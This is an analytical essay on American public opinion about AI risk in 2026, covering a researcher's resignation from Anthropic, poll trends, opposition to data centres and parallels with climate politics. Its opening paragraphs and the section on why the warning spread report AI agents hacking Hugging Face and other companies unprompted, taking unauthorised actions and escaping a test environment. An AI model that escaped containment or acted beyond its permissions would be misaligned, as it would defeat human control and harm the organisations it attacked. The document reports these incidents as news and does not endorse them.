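In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website whose break-in Engagious described to its focus groups. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Models being tested by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, also took unauthorised actions in the real world. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, and that the incidents alarmed many of their researchers.

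The same month, after reports that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, employees of the leading AI companies published their letter on pacing AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. The signatories included senior figures such as OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Monday 7 September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. In his post he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that staff at Anthropic had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. He later told Axios that he had not seen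 Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to lead companies to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked into real companies without being asked to.

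Other alarming news came out that week. On the Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured slowing down. On the Tuesday, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, and said it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that on the Wednesday the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improved.

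### How far the warning travelled

Coxon was less senior than most of the people who had given similar warnings, but his post reached far more people than theirs. Lichtenberg collected the view counts on X, the social network formerly called Twitter:

| Post | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
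| Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 100 million within days |

Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to "shiny products". Sharma, who worked on Anthropic's safeguards, warned that the world was in peril. Coxon's count soon passed 115 million, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

These numbers cover different periods and measure views, not people. Someone who scrolls past a post three times may add three views without reading it, and the total does not show how many readers were American. But the difference is too large for these problems to explain. Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days, which had not happened after the earlier warnings.

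Warnings also reach people by routes other than X. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and gave his warning to the New York Times. People referred to his departure for years, and view counts on X would not reflect most of its effect.

### An audience that had already soured

Americans had turned against AI well before the summer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters a few weeks earlier, 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

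Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that some of this was a return to earlier attitudes. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls also fell after 2023 and then recovered. Both measures may partly reflect how people feel about AI in general, which would help explain why concern about extinction fell in 2023 and 2024 even as AI systems became more powerful.

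Young adults' views changed most. Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of this age group were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 47% in 2025. Among all adults, the share rose only two points, to 52%.

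Worry about jobs had grown too. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% eleven months earlier. The share of workers concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete had risen from 21% to 30%.

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, grew especially fast. According to Lichtenberg, several organisations that track opinion on data centres first found majority opposition in February and March 2026. In March, Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. When it offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the reasons concerned AI itself, so the answers can't show whether fear of the technology played a part.

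The best evidence on this comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 people took part both times. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, accounting for all of the increase, while mild opposition fell slightly. The rise was just as large among people who answered both times, so a change in who took the survey does not explain it.

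Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI also barely changed. People had become much more hostile to data centres without becoming gloomier about AI. This suggests that they were reacting to the buildings, or to the effect they expected on their bills, and it weakens the idea that anger over data centres was turning into a general fear of AI.

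Comparing results from different pollsters can easily exaggerate the growth in opposition to data centres. In almost the same weeks, Annenberg found 49% opposed and Quinnipiac 65%, but Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 30% did. By September, Gallup and YouGov had both found at least 71% against one nearby, more than opposed a nuclear plant. That is at least 22 points above Annenberg's spring figure, but much of the gap could come from the different questions.

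The backlash also had practical effects. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

### What the autumn polls measured

On 16 September, about a week after Coxon's post, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. All three articles may describe the same poll, so they shouldn't count as separate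 findings.

At the start of June, YouGov (2026) had written that most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. The two headlines do not establish that millions of people changed their minds over the summer, because the polls came from different organisations and a small change in wording can produce a majority. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% can truthfully say both that AI could destroy humanity and that they do not see it as an existential threat.

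In a second Quinnipiac University poll, released on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 73% in all. Quinnipiac's March release reported no such question, so these results don't show whether concern had risen.

That figure is 28 points above the 45% who told YouGov in April that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. But YouGov's respondents were much more likely to say they weren't sure, and among people who gave an opinion the gap is about 20 points.

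Wording could explain much of what remains, since Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. YouGov asked a similarly mild question in Britain nine months before Coxon resigned and found 75% concerned, so a question like Quinnipiac's might also have produced a high figure in America in the spring.

In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question from March. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change in the share expecting more harm was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The summer's events could have made people slightly more pessimistic about daily life, but not by anything close to the 11-point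 rise of the previous year.

People can reasonably become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to that question. A chatbot that helps them write letters is still useful even if a more powerful system might escape control in five years. They may also have already expected more harm than good, in which case they have no more pessimistic answer to choose.

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity. Only 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the danger that Coxon and his colleagues described. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% of Americans had that concern but didn't choose AI agents as the greater worry. Many of them may have been thinking of weapons or terrorists, so a question about survival covers more than loss of control.

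The clearest sign of a rise in concern comes from YouGov. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in mid-September, reports that liberals were much more concerned than in 2023. But in April 2026 the national figure had been 45%, about the same as in April 2023. Unless other groups had become much less concerned by April and then recovered, a good part of the increase among liberals must have come after April.

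Two more YouGov articles also report rising concern about AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on interviews from 18 to 21 September. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared at about the same time, after what it called a series of warnings that week. Britons had heard much of the same news as Americans, but they don't pay American electricity bills or vote on American data centres. If worry rose in both countries at once, the cause is more likely to be something they shared than something local.

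In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. In May, YouGov (2026) had found 71%, 27% and 2%. The results probably differ because the two organisations recruit and question people differently, rather than because Americans became more relaxed during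 a summer of AI break-ins.

About eight in ten people in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. These answers compare aims for AI policy, so they don't show how voters would rank AI against prices, health care or immigration. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was jobs, including his own.

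The questions that pollsters repeated in the same words give a much calmer picture than the September headlines:

| Question | Pollster | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
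| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |

The table is good evidence that general attitudes to AI changed slowly in the months before September. But none of these questions mentions extinction, and Pew and Annenberg finished interviewing before Coxon's post, so the table is weak evidence about what people thought of extinction afterwards.

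### Whether the warnings were marketing

Some people saw the warnings as advertising. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or a calculated attempt to sell fear.

Coxon had anticipated the charge and denied it in his post. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is a strong reply but not a perfect one, because he still owned a stake in OpenAI. However, publicly accusing OpenAI of acting irresponsibly was an unlikely way to raise the value of that stake.

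The reply doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who stayed. A better defence of them is that such opinions were common long before there were any shares to sell. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. When the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. These researchers were answering a survey alongside hundreds of others, which does very little to promote any company.

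Critics can answer that a sincere belief may also be useful to a company, and that Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most worried about safety. That could explain why it tolerates such statements. It is harder to see how Anthropic gained when a senior employee said publicly, just before the sale, that the company had no plan for controlling the technology it was racing to build. Investors might take that as a sign of the technology's power, but also as a reason to expect lawsuits and strict regulation.

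Many Americans were alarmed about AI even though they distrusted the companies building it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of adults (73 + 74 − 100) were in both groups. For some of them, distrust may have been a reason for concern, since hearing that a technology is dangerous is more frightening if you think badly of those who control it.

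### Why this warning spread

Because of the incidents, Coxon's readers could check his claims against recent news, which Leike's readers couldn't do. A warning about losing control of AI was mostly a forecast in May 2024, but by September 2026 AI systems had broken out of tests and into other companies' computers. In the August focus groups, a description of the Hugging Face incident worked better than executives' warnings. Coxon's post can't have caused that result, because the groups took place before he resigned.

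But the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter had been public for weeks without a comparable reaction. The incidents may have made people ready to believe a warning without being enough to make them pay attention to one.

The credibility of insiders is part of the answer, but rank clearly isn't, since Hinton had a far greater reputation than Coxon. Unlike Hinton's warning, Coxon's was publicly confirmed by people who still worked at the company, including the head of the relevant research team. Readers can dismiss someone who resigns as disgruntled or unusually anxious, but that is much harder when colleagues who stayed agree with him. Axios judged that Hubinger's support made the post vastly more explosive, which the timing makes plausible, but there is no way to test it.

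Lichtenberg gives more weight to the audience. When Hinton resigned in 2023, there was no public backlash against AI for his warning to build on, and when Leike left OpenAI a year later, there was hardly any opposition to data centres. By September 2026 a majority of Americans were hostile and receptive to a post accusing AI companies of recklessness.

Sharma's post is a problem for this explanation. He resigned in February 2026, just as majorities were turning against data centres and around the time 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Yet his warning drew about one-hundredth of the views that Coxon's did. Between the two posts, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, but expectations of AI's effect on the country had not worsened by mid-July, and expectations about daily life were no worse in September than in March. Public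 hostility to AI probably helped Coxon's post spread, but it was already present when Sharma posted. The incidents came between the two resignations, and no senior colleague's endorsement became part of Sharma's story as one did for Coxon, so those two explanations fit the difference better.

Chance may have mattered as well, and a hundredfold difference in views does not require a hundredfold difference in anything else. Suppose a post gets 100,000 views from the author's own followers, and each view leads on average to *R* more because some readers share it. Those views lead to more in turn, so the total is

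100,000 × (1 + *R* + *R*² + …) = 100,000 / (1 − *R*)

If *R* is 0.9, the post gets a million views. If *R* is 0.999, it gets 100 million, though readers are only 11% more likely to pass it on. That small difference could come from better timing, a clearer first sentence or one celebrity's repost. This is only an illustration, because real posts eventually run out of new readers and X's software selects what people see. But it shows that a modest increase in people's readiness to share a warning could have produced the whole difference in views, so the number of views is a poor measure of how much public opinion had changed since February.

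### What the dates of the polls can show

Interview dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. The rise in opposition to data centres that Annenberg measured was complete by 19 July, before Coxon's post, so the post did not contribute to it. The 11-point rise in expectations of harm that Quinnipiac measured came before March. In August, also before the post, the Existential Risk Observatory found that 34% of Americans named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. The fear of extinction was therefore already spreading, though Coxon's post may have brought it to a much larger audience.

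Changes in opinion after the resignation are hard to attribute to any one event because so much happened at once. The Hugging Face break-in, the incidents at other developers, the employees' letter, Coxon's post, Hubinger's support for it and OpenAI's announcements all came between YouGov's April and September polls on extinction. Ortutay and Sanders note that by mid-September even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If concern rose by ten points over those months, any of these could have contributed, and so could the gradual souring on AI that had begun the year before.

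Polls taken closer together would make it easier to tell which events affected opinion. The Economist and YouGov polled Americans from 28 to 31 August and again from 18 to 21 September. Asking about extinction in both polls would separate the effects of September's events from those of the spring and most of the summer. It still wouldn't separate Coxon's effect from Hubinger's, or either from the effect of two weeks of television coverage.

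People interviewed within a few days of a big story also still have it fresh in their minds, so the polls that made headlines on 16 and 18 September probably show concern near its peak. The Quinnipiac and Associated Press polls came somewhat later but used different questions, so comparing them with the earlier polls can't show whether concern had begun to fade.

Annenberg is unusually well placed to study individual changes of mind, because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice before the resignation. Their answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of only 0.64 between the spring and the summer, although the overall result hardly moved. Many people were evidently changing their answers in both directions even in a quiet period. A third interview would show whether their answers changed more after September. It would not show whether their views on extinction had changed,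 because neither of the first two surveys included a question about it.

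## After the peak: fading attention and division by party

Public alarm about a problem can fade because people lose interest, or because the issue becomes partisan and one side stops worrying. Americans' concern about climate change fell sharply after 2007. Researchers have debated why ever since, and their explanations suggest what could happen to the alarm about AI that rose in 2026.

### The issue-attention cycle

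Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that most "crises" in American life come and go because the public grows interested and then bored, more than because conditions change. Downs, an economist, divided the process into five stages:

1. Experts or campaigners are already alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once people take an interest.
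2. Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, alarm the public. People are also enthusiastic, because they believe society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People gradually learn that a solution would cost a great deal and that large groups would have to make sacrifices, because the arrangements behind the problem also benefit somebody. Cars cause traffic jams and smog, but millions of people value being able to drive.
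4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others are simply bored. By then another problem has usually reached the second stage and is competing for their attention.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the excitement nearly always survive, and the problem gets more attention on average than it did in the first stage.

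Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle, usually those with three features. They harm a minority of people, often less than 15% of the population, they result from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. AI catastrophe has the first two features. It hasn't happened, so nobody is suffering from it, and the systems that might cause it are useful to many people and profitable to a few. But AI is still exciting. Downs thought public interest in the problems behind the riots declined once the riots were no longer on television every night, whereas AI companies keep producing new systems and, in 2026, new incidents.

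Governments and other organisations seem to respond while interest is high. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 test of Downs's idea, found that organisations were most active on an issue when public concern peaked or just afterwards.

The stages have no fixed length, and Downs allowed for revivals, so almost any rise and fall in interest will fit the cycle in hindsight. A stricter test is whether interest falls for the reasons he gave.

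### Why climate concern fell after 2007

In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*.

Some of this looks like Downs's cycle. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in May 2006, and *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) found that it raised concern strongly but briefly. Concern then fell sharply in 2008, while politicians were debating comprehensive climate legislation and people might have been learning what a solution would cost them. The financial crisis that autumn also gave them something else to worry about.

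Scruggs and Benegal (2012) examined about thirty years of opinion polls and concluded that economic insecurity during the recession was the most likely reason for the decline. Polls from European countries, where American party politics can't be the explanation, supported this. Scruggs and Benegal expected concern to recover along with the job market, and it eventually did. Gallup's figure rose from 25% in 2011 to 45% in 2017, although most of that increase came after 2015, years after unemployment had begun to fall.

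Other researchers gave more weight to politicians. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010, then tested which factors were associated with its rises and falls. Statements by Democrats in Congress in favour of action raised concern the most, and Republican votes against environmental measures lowered it the most. Media coverage, war, unemployment and economic growth also affected concern. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and scientific information had very little.

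Nine years of quarterly readings give only 36 data points, which makes it hard to separate so many influences, especially from 2008 to 2010, when the economy slumped and Republicans in Congress increasingly voted against environmental measures. The order of events helps a little. Brulle and Jenkins report that concern began to decline in late 2007, well before the financial collapse of autumn 2008. A recession alone would not explain why concern rose again briefly in 2009, when unemployment was still climbing and Democrats in the House of Representatives were pushing for climate legislation.

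Panel surveys provide a better test because researchers can check whether the people hurt most by the recession changed their minds most. E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* describes a study of about 1,000 people interviewed in 2008 and again in 2011. Local unemployment, falling house prices and self-reported harm from the recession made no significant difference to their views on climate change. Support for climate policy fell more among people whose members of Congress had voted against environmental measures.

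That doesn't prove the votes changed people's minds. Many districts elected more conservative representatives in 2010, and people there may have turned against climate policy first and then chosen politicians who agreed with them. The comparison could also understate the recession's effect, because people who kept their jobs and homes still heard bad economic news.

A later study, *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021), suggests why researchers keep getting different answers about whether the economy affects climate concern. It used a large panel survey and found that economic conditions meaningfully affected concern only among people in the labour force, who have the most to gain or lose. A study that averages their answers with those of pensioners and students could easily find little effect.

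What neither boredom nor recession explains is why the two parties moved in opposite directions. McCright and Dunlap (2011) analysed Gallup polls that asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun:

| Year | Democrats who said yes | Republicans who said yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 60% | about 49% | 11 points |
| 2010 | about 70% | about 29% | 41 points |

Belief fell by 20 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. If fatigue with the subject or job losses alone explained the change, belief should have fallen in both parties. The recession could still have lowered worry in both parties for a while, since this question measured only belief, but the lasting change was the division between them.

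### How well the cycle fits AI in 2023 and 2024

The ten-point fall in Americans' concern about extinction from AI between April 2023 and the end of 2024 superficially resembles Downs's cycle. ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement drew attention to the danger, and interest then declined. As Downs would have predicted, an institution from that period also survived, since the American government kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

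The reasons he gave fit much less well. In his third stage, people discover that a solution would be expensive, but in 2023 few Americans had heard of any proposal that would have cost them anything. People also cannot simply have forgotten the danger, because YouGov named it in the question each time and unprompted mentions did not fall.

The explanations for the fall in climate concern don't apply to AI either, because there was no recession in those years and the parties had not taken opposite sides. It seems more likely that people worried less because using chatbots reassured them, not because they got bored. Concern had also returned to its 2023 level by April 2026, a larger recovery than the occasional revival Downs described.

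The autumn of 2026 looks more like his second stage. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Slower development was hardly a sacrifice for most respondents, though, since 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. Nobody yet knows how many would still support strict rules if they expected to lose money or a tool they used every day as a result.

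### How a shared worry becomes a party issue

Few people have time to study climate science or AI safety, so many take their opinions from politicians they trust. Political scientists call a statement or vote that people use in this way a cue. Because people follow cues, supporters of both parties have a reason to agree when their leaders give the same cue, but they move apart when their leaders disagree.

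Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* describes the standard account of how race came to divide the parties. Carmines and Stimson argued in *Issue Evolution* (1989) that party leaders took opposing positions on race after 1964 and that voters followed them.

Division among politicians also changes how people use evidence. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* reports two survey experiments, one about drilling and one about immigration. When the parties were polarised, people relied more on party endorsements and less on substantive information to form their opinions, yet they were more confident in those opinions.

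Beliefs are hard to correct once an issue has divided people by party, as vaccines have. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* describes an experiment in which accurate information made people think vaccines less harmful only when it came from somebody in their own party. Democrats and Republicans reacted in much the same way. If AI became as divisive, a Democrat's warning might make no difference to Republicans, however good the evidence was.

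People may also react against the other party's leaders. Merkley and Stecula, who studied party cues in climate news, argued that Republican voters became more sceptical partly in response to messages from prominent Democrats. Gore's film may be an example. It raised concern for about a year, but Gore had been the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, and in 2007 Republicans began to question the seriousness of climate change more loudly. A politician who warns about a risk could therefore raise public concern at first but later divide the public by party.

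### The parties and AI so far

American opinion about AI began to divide by party in 2026, with the parties taking the reverse of their positions in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI until 2025, when the two parties were almost level. The share of Democrats who felt this way had risen steadily from 31% in 2021, while the share of Republicans had fallen by 9 points in two years.

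In the 2026 polls, Democrats and liberals were clearly more worried. The last row of the table comes from the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports its results by party. Positive gaps mean Democrats or liberals were more worried.

| Question | Source and date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap in points |
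|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| The same | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov, 2023 (by ideology) | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| The same | YouGov, September 2026 (by ideology) | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | +9 |
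| AI risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Fortune, October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about +25 |

Independents were in between on the seriousness of AI risks, at 45%. The questions differ too much to show exactly how fast the gap grew, and only two of them appear twice. But the change in YouGov's figures on extinction is too large to be explained by chance. If the September poll was about the usual size, with similar weights and about a third of respondents in each group, the standard error of the gap between liberals and conservatives would be about 5 points, and the 17-point gap is more than three times that.

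YouGov had already found a 9-point gap between the parties in the spring, on the similar question about "a technology", so the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation can't have started the division, though they may have widened it. Only liberals were more concerned than in 2023, although conservatives could have read about the same break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. The events could still have affected conservatives if their concern fell in 2024 and then recovered, as the national figure did. Two readings three years apart can't show whether that happened.

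Part of the gap may reflect who is in government. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. Democrats' views on AI don't easily explain why more of them trusted the European Union than their own country.

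Matto Mildenberger, who worked on the study of climate opinion in 2008 and 2011, told E&E News that Republicans' opinion of the economy improved when Trump first took office, though the economy had hardly changed. Republicans may likewise have become calmer about AI because a president they trust was responsible for it. Trump has also given them a direct cue by opposing a slowdown in AI development, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

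### Why the division is not yet settled

The partisan gap in climate opinion grew mainly because Republicans stopped believing in the problem. The gap on extinction from AI has grown because liberals became more worried while conservatives' views changed little. Still, 44% of conservatives are concerned, which gives campaigners a large conservative audience. On Pew's broader question about AI in daily life, however, Republicans' concern fell between 2023 and 2025.

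Support for safety rules is too high for most people in either party to oppose them. Suppose that Republicans and people who lean Republican make up about 45% of adults. Even if all of the 14% who did not support independent safety standards in Quinnipiac University's poll were in this group, 31 of every 45 Republicans, or about 69%, would still support them. Most people in both parties also told the Associated Press and NORC that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers.

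Republicans and Democrats agreed less about other aims. According to Fortune, Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats harm to the environment. These differences are familiar, and the debate would probably divide people more if it moved from human control to any of those subjects. But few Americans yet thought either party was better at handling AI.

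Politicians have not divided neatly by party either. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) notes that Congress almost unanimously defeated a ban on state AI regulation, and that Trump later issued an order against the wishes of voters in both Democratic and Republican states. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal jointly proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Politicians in both parties also responded quickly to Coxon's warning. Republican voters who worry about AI can therefore find politicians in their party who share their concern, although Trump mostly does not.

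The argument about extinction also has no obvious connection with left and right. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, experts disagreed about extinction mostly over forecasts and causes. Their arguments about jobs were partly about values, such as whether governments should step in when a change benefits people on average but hurts some of them, which American parties already disagree about. However, the dispute over climate change was also about causes and forecasts and still became partisan, so the content of a disagreement gives only limited protection against division by party.

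Jobs may be the more likely source of partisan division. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found that North Americans' beliefs about the economic effects of AI tend to follow existing political divides. The researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit this.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, are less sure that AI will divide people. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, they recorded participants' stated views and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They concluded that making AI a political issue makes people harder to mobilise. Support for the most extreme petitions fell, which made opinion less polarised. They suggested that a technology with such uncertain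 effects might not divide voters as past economic shocks had, and that this could explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on it. The study covered AI and automation in the economy, so its findings may not apply to fears of extinction, and it predates the events of summer 2026.

### What could harden the division

Agreement between parties on a new subject can be misleading, because it may last only until somebody proposes something specific. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied how American states passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022, when Democrats and Republicans often voted together. They surveyed 129 state legislators and examined four cases in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four "partisan triggers":

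- how people define the problem, for example as bias, public safety or competition with China
- which policy tools they propose, since a duty to disclose information divides legislators less than strict regulation or redistribution does
- who takes part, because both parties listen to academics but may distrust campaigners or companies that they associate with the other side
- which existing area of policy the issue joins, such as education, policing or the environment, because some of these already divide the parties

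Supporters of AI laws could often avoid these triggers by choosing which policy area to present a proposal under, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". One Idaho bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its supporters presented the bill as a matter of openness about AI and avoided the old quarrel over criminal justice. A computer science professor testified, and the cash bail industry, which the software threatened, also wanted regulation. In Colorado, supporters of limits on facial recognition won votes from both parties by treating it as an issue for schools as well as the police.

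The study probably makes early agreement look more common than it was. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and the case studies covered only bills that became law, so they left out any that failed because of party conflict. Even so, Jacobson and colleagues thought the opportunities for agreement were shrinking, because companies had begun lobbying in a more coordinated way and legislators had moved from mild rules to stronger ones.

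The four triggers suggest that the present agreement on AI catastrophe is fragile. "Guardrails" and "human control" are broad enough for almost anyone to support. A compulsory pause in training new systems would be much more specific, and its opponents could describe it as a gift to China or as government control of business. Opponents of data centres could tie AI risk to environmental policy, on which the parties are already far apart. But an incident that looked like a failure of national security might win over Republicans who would ignore it if Democrats presented it as a failure of regulation.

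### Signs that AI is following climate change

The most direct sign would be a fall in conservatives' concern. If the gap grows only because liberals become more worried, a large minority of conservatives may still want safety rules. People would notice a fall early only if YouGov asked its question about extinction every few months and published the results by party.

Votes in Congress might give an earlier warning. In Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins's study, Republican votes against environmental measures were associated with falling concern about climate change, so a series of party-line votes on AI safety would be more worrying than one hostile speech. The near-unanimous vote against the ban on state regulation is a useful baseline, but it was also about states' rights. A vote on federal rules for AI companies would be a harder test of agreement between the parties.

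Another sign would be division among the people who know most. McCright and Dunlap found that more educated Democrats were more likely to be concerned about climate change, but that education had a weaker or opposite effect among Republicans. If the same happened with AI, the gap between the parties would be widest among people who follow the subject closely, and explaining the danger to more people would not close it.

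Wildfires in California increased support for climate measures in Democratic areas but hardly at all in Republican ones. If the next serious AI incident instead raised concern by similar amounts in both parties, that would suggest people were still judging the evidence for themselves.

A change of president would help show whether the parties are lastingly divided over AI or are reacting to whoever is in power. Republicans were the more concerned party on Pew's question in 2023, under Joe Biden, but no longer were by 2025, under Trump. If the gap depends on who runs the government, it should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next takes office. The gap over climate change, by contrast, widened under George W. Bush and was wider still under Barack Obama.

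## When public concern leads to law

Public alarm about a danger often fades before governments take binding action. New laws tend to follow when someone has already prepared a workable proposal and politicians have a reason to adopt it. In the autumn of 2026, alarm about AI in the United States quickly produced statements, bills and a voluntary agreement with companies, but Congress does not appear to have passed a law on catastrophic risk by early December.

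### Problems, solutions and politics

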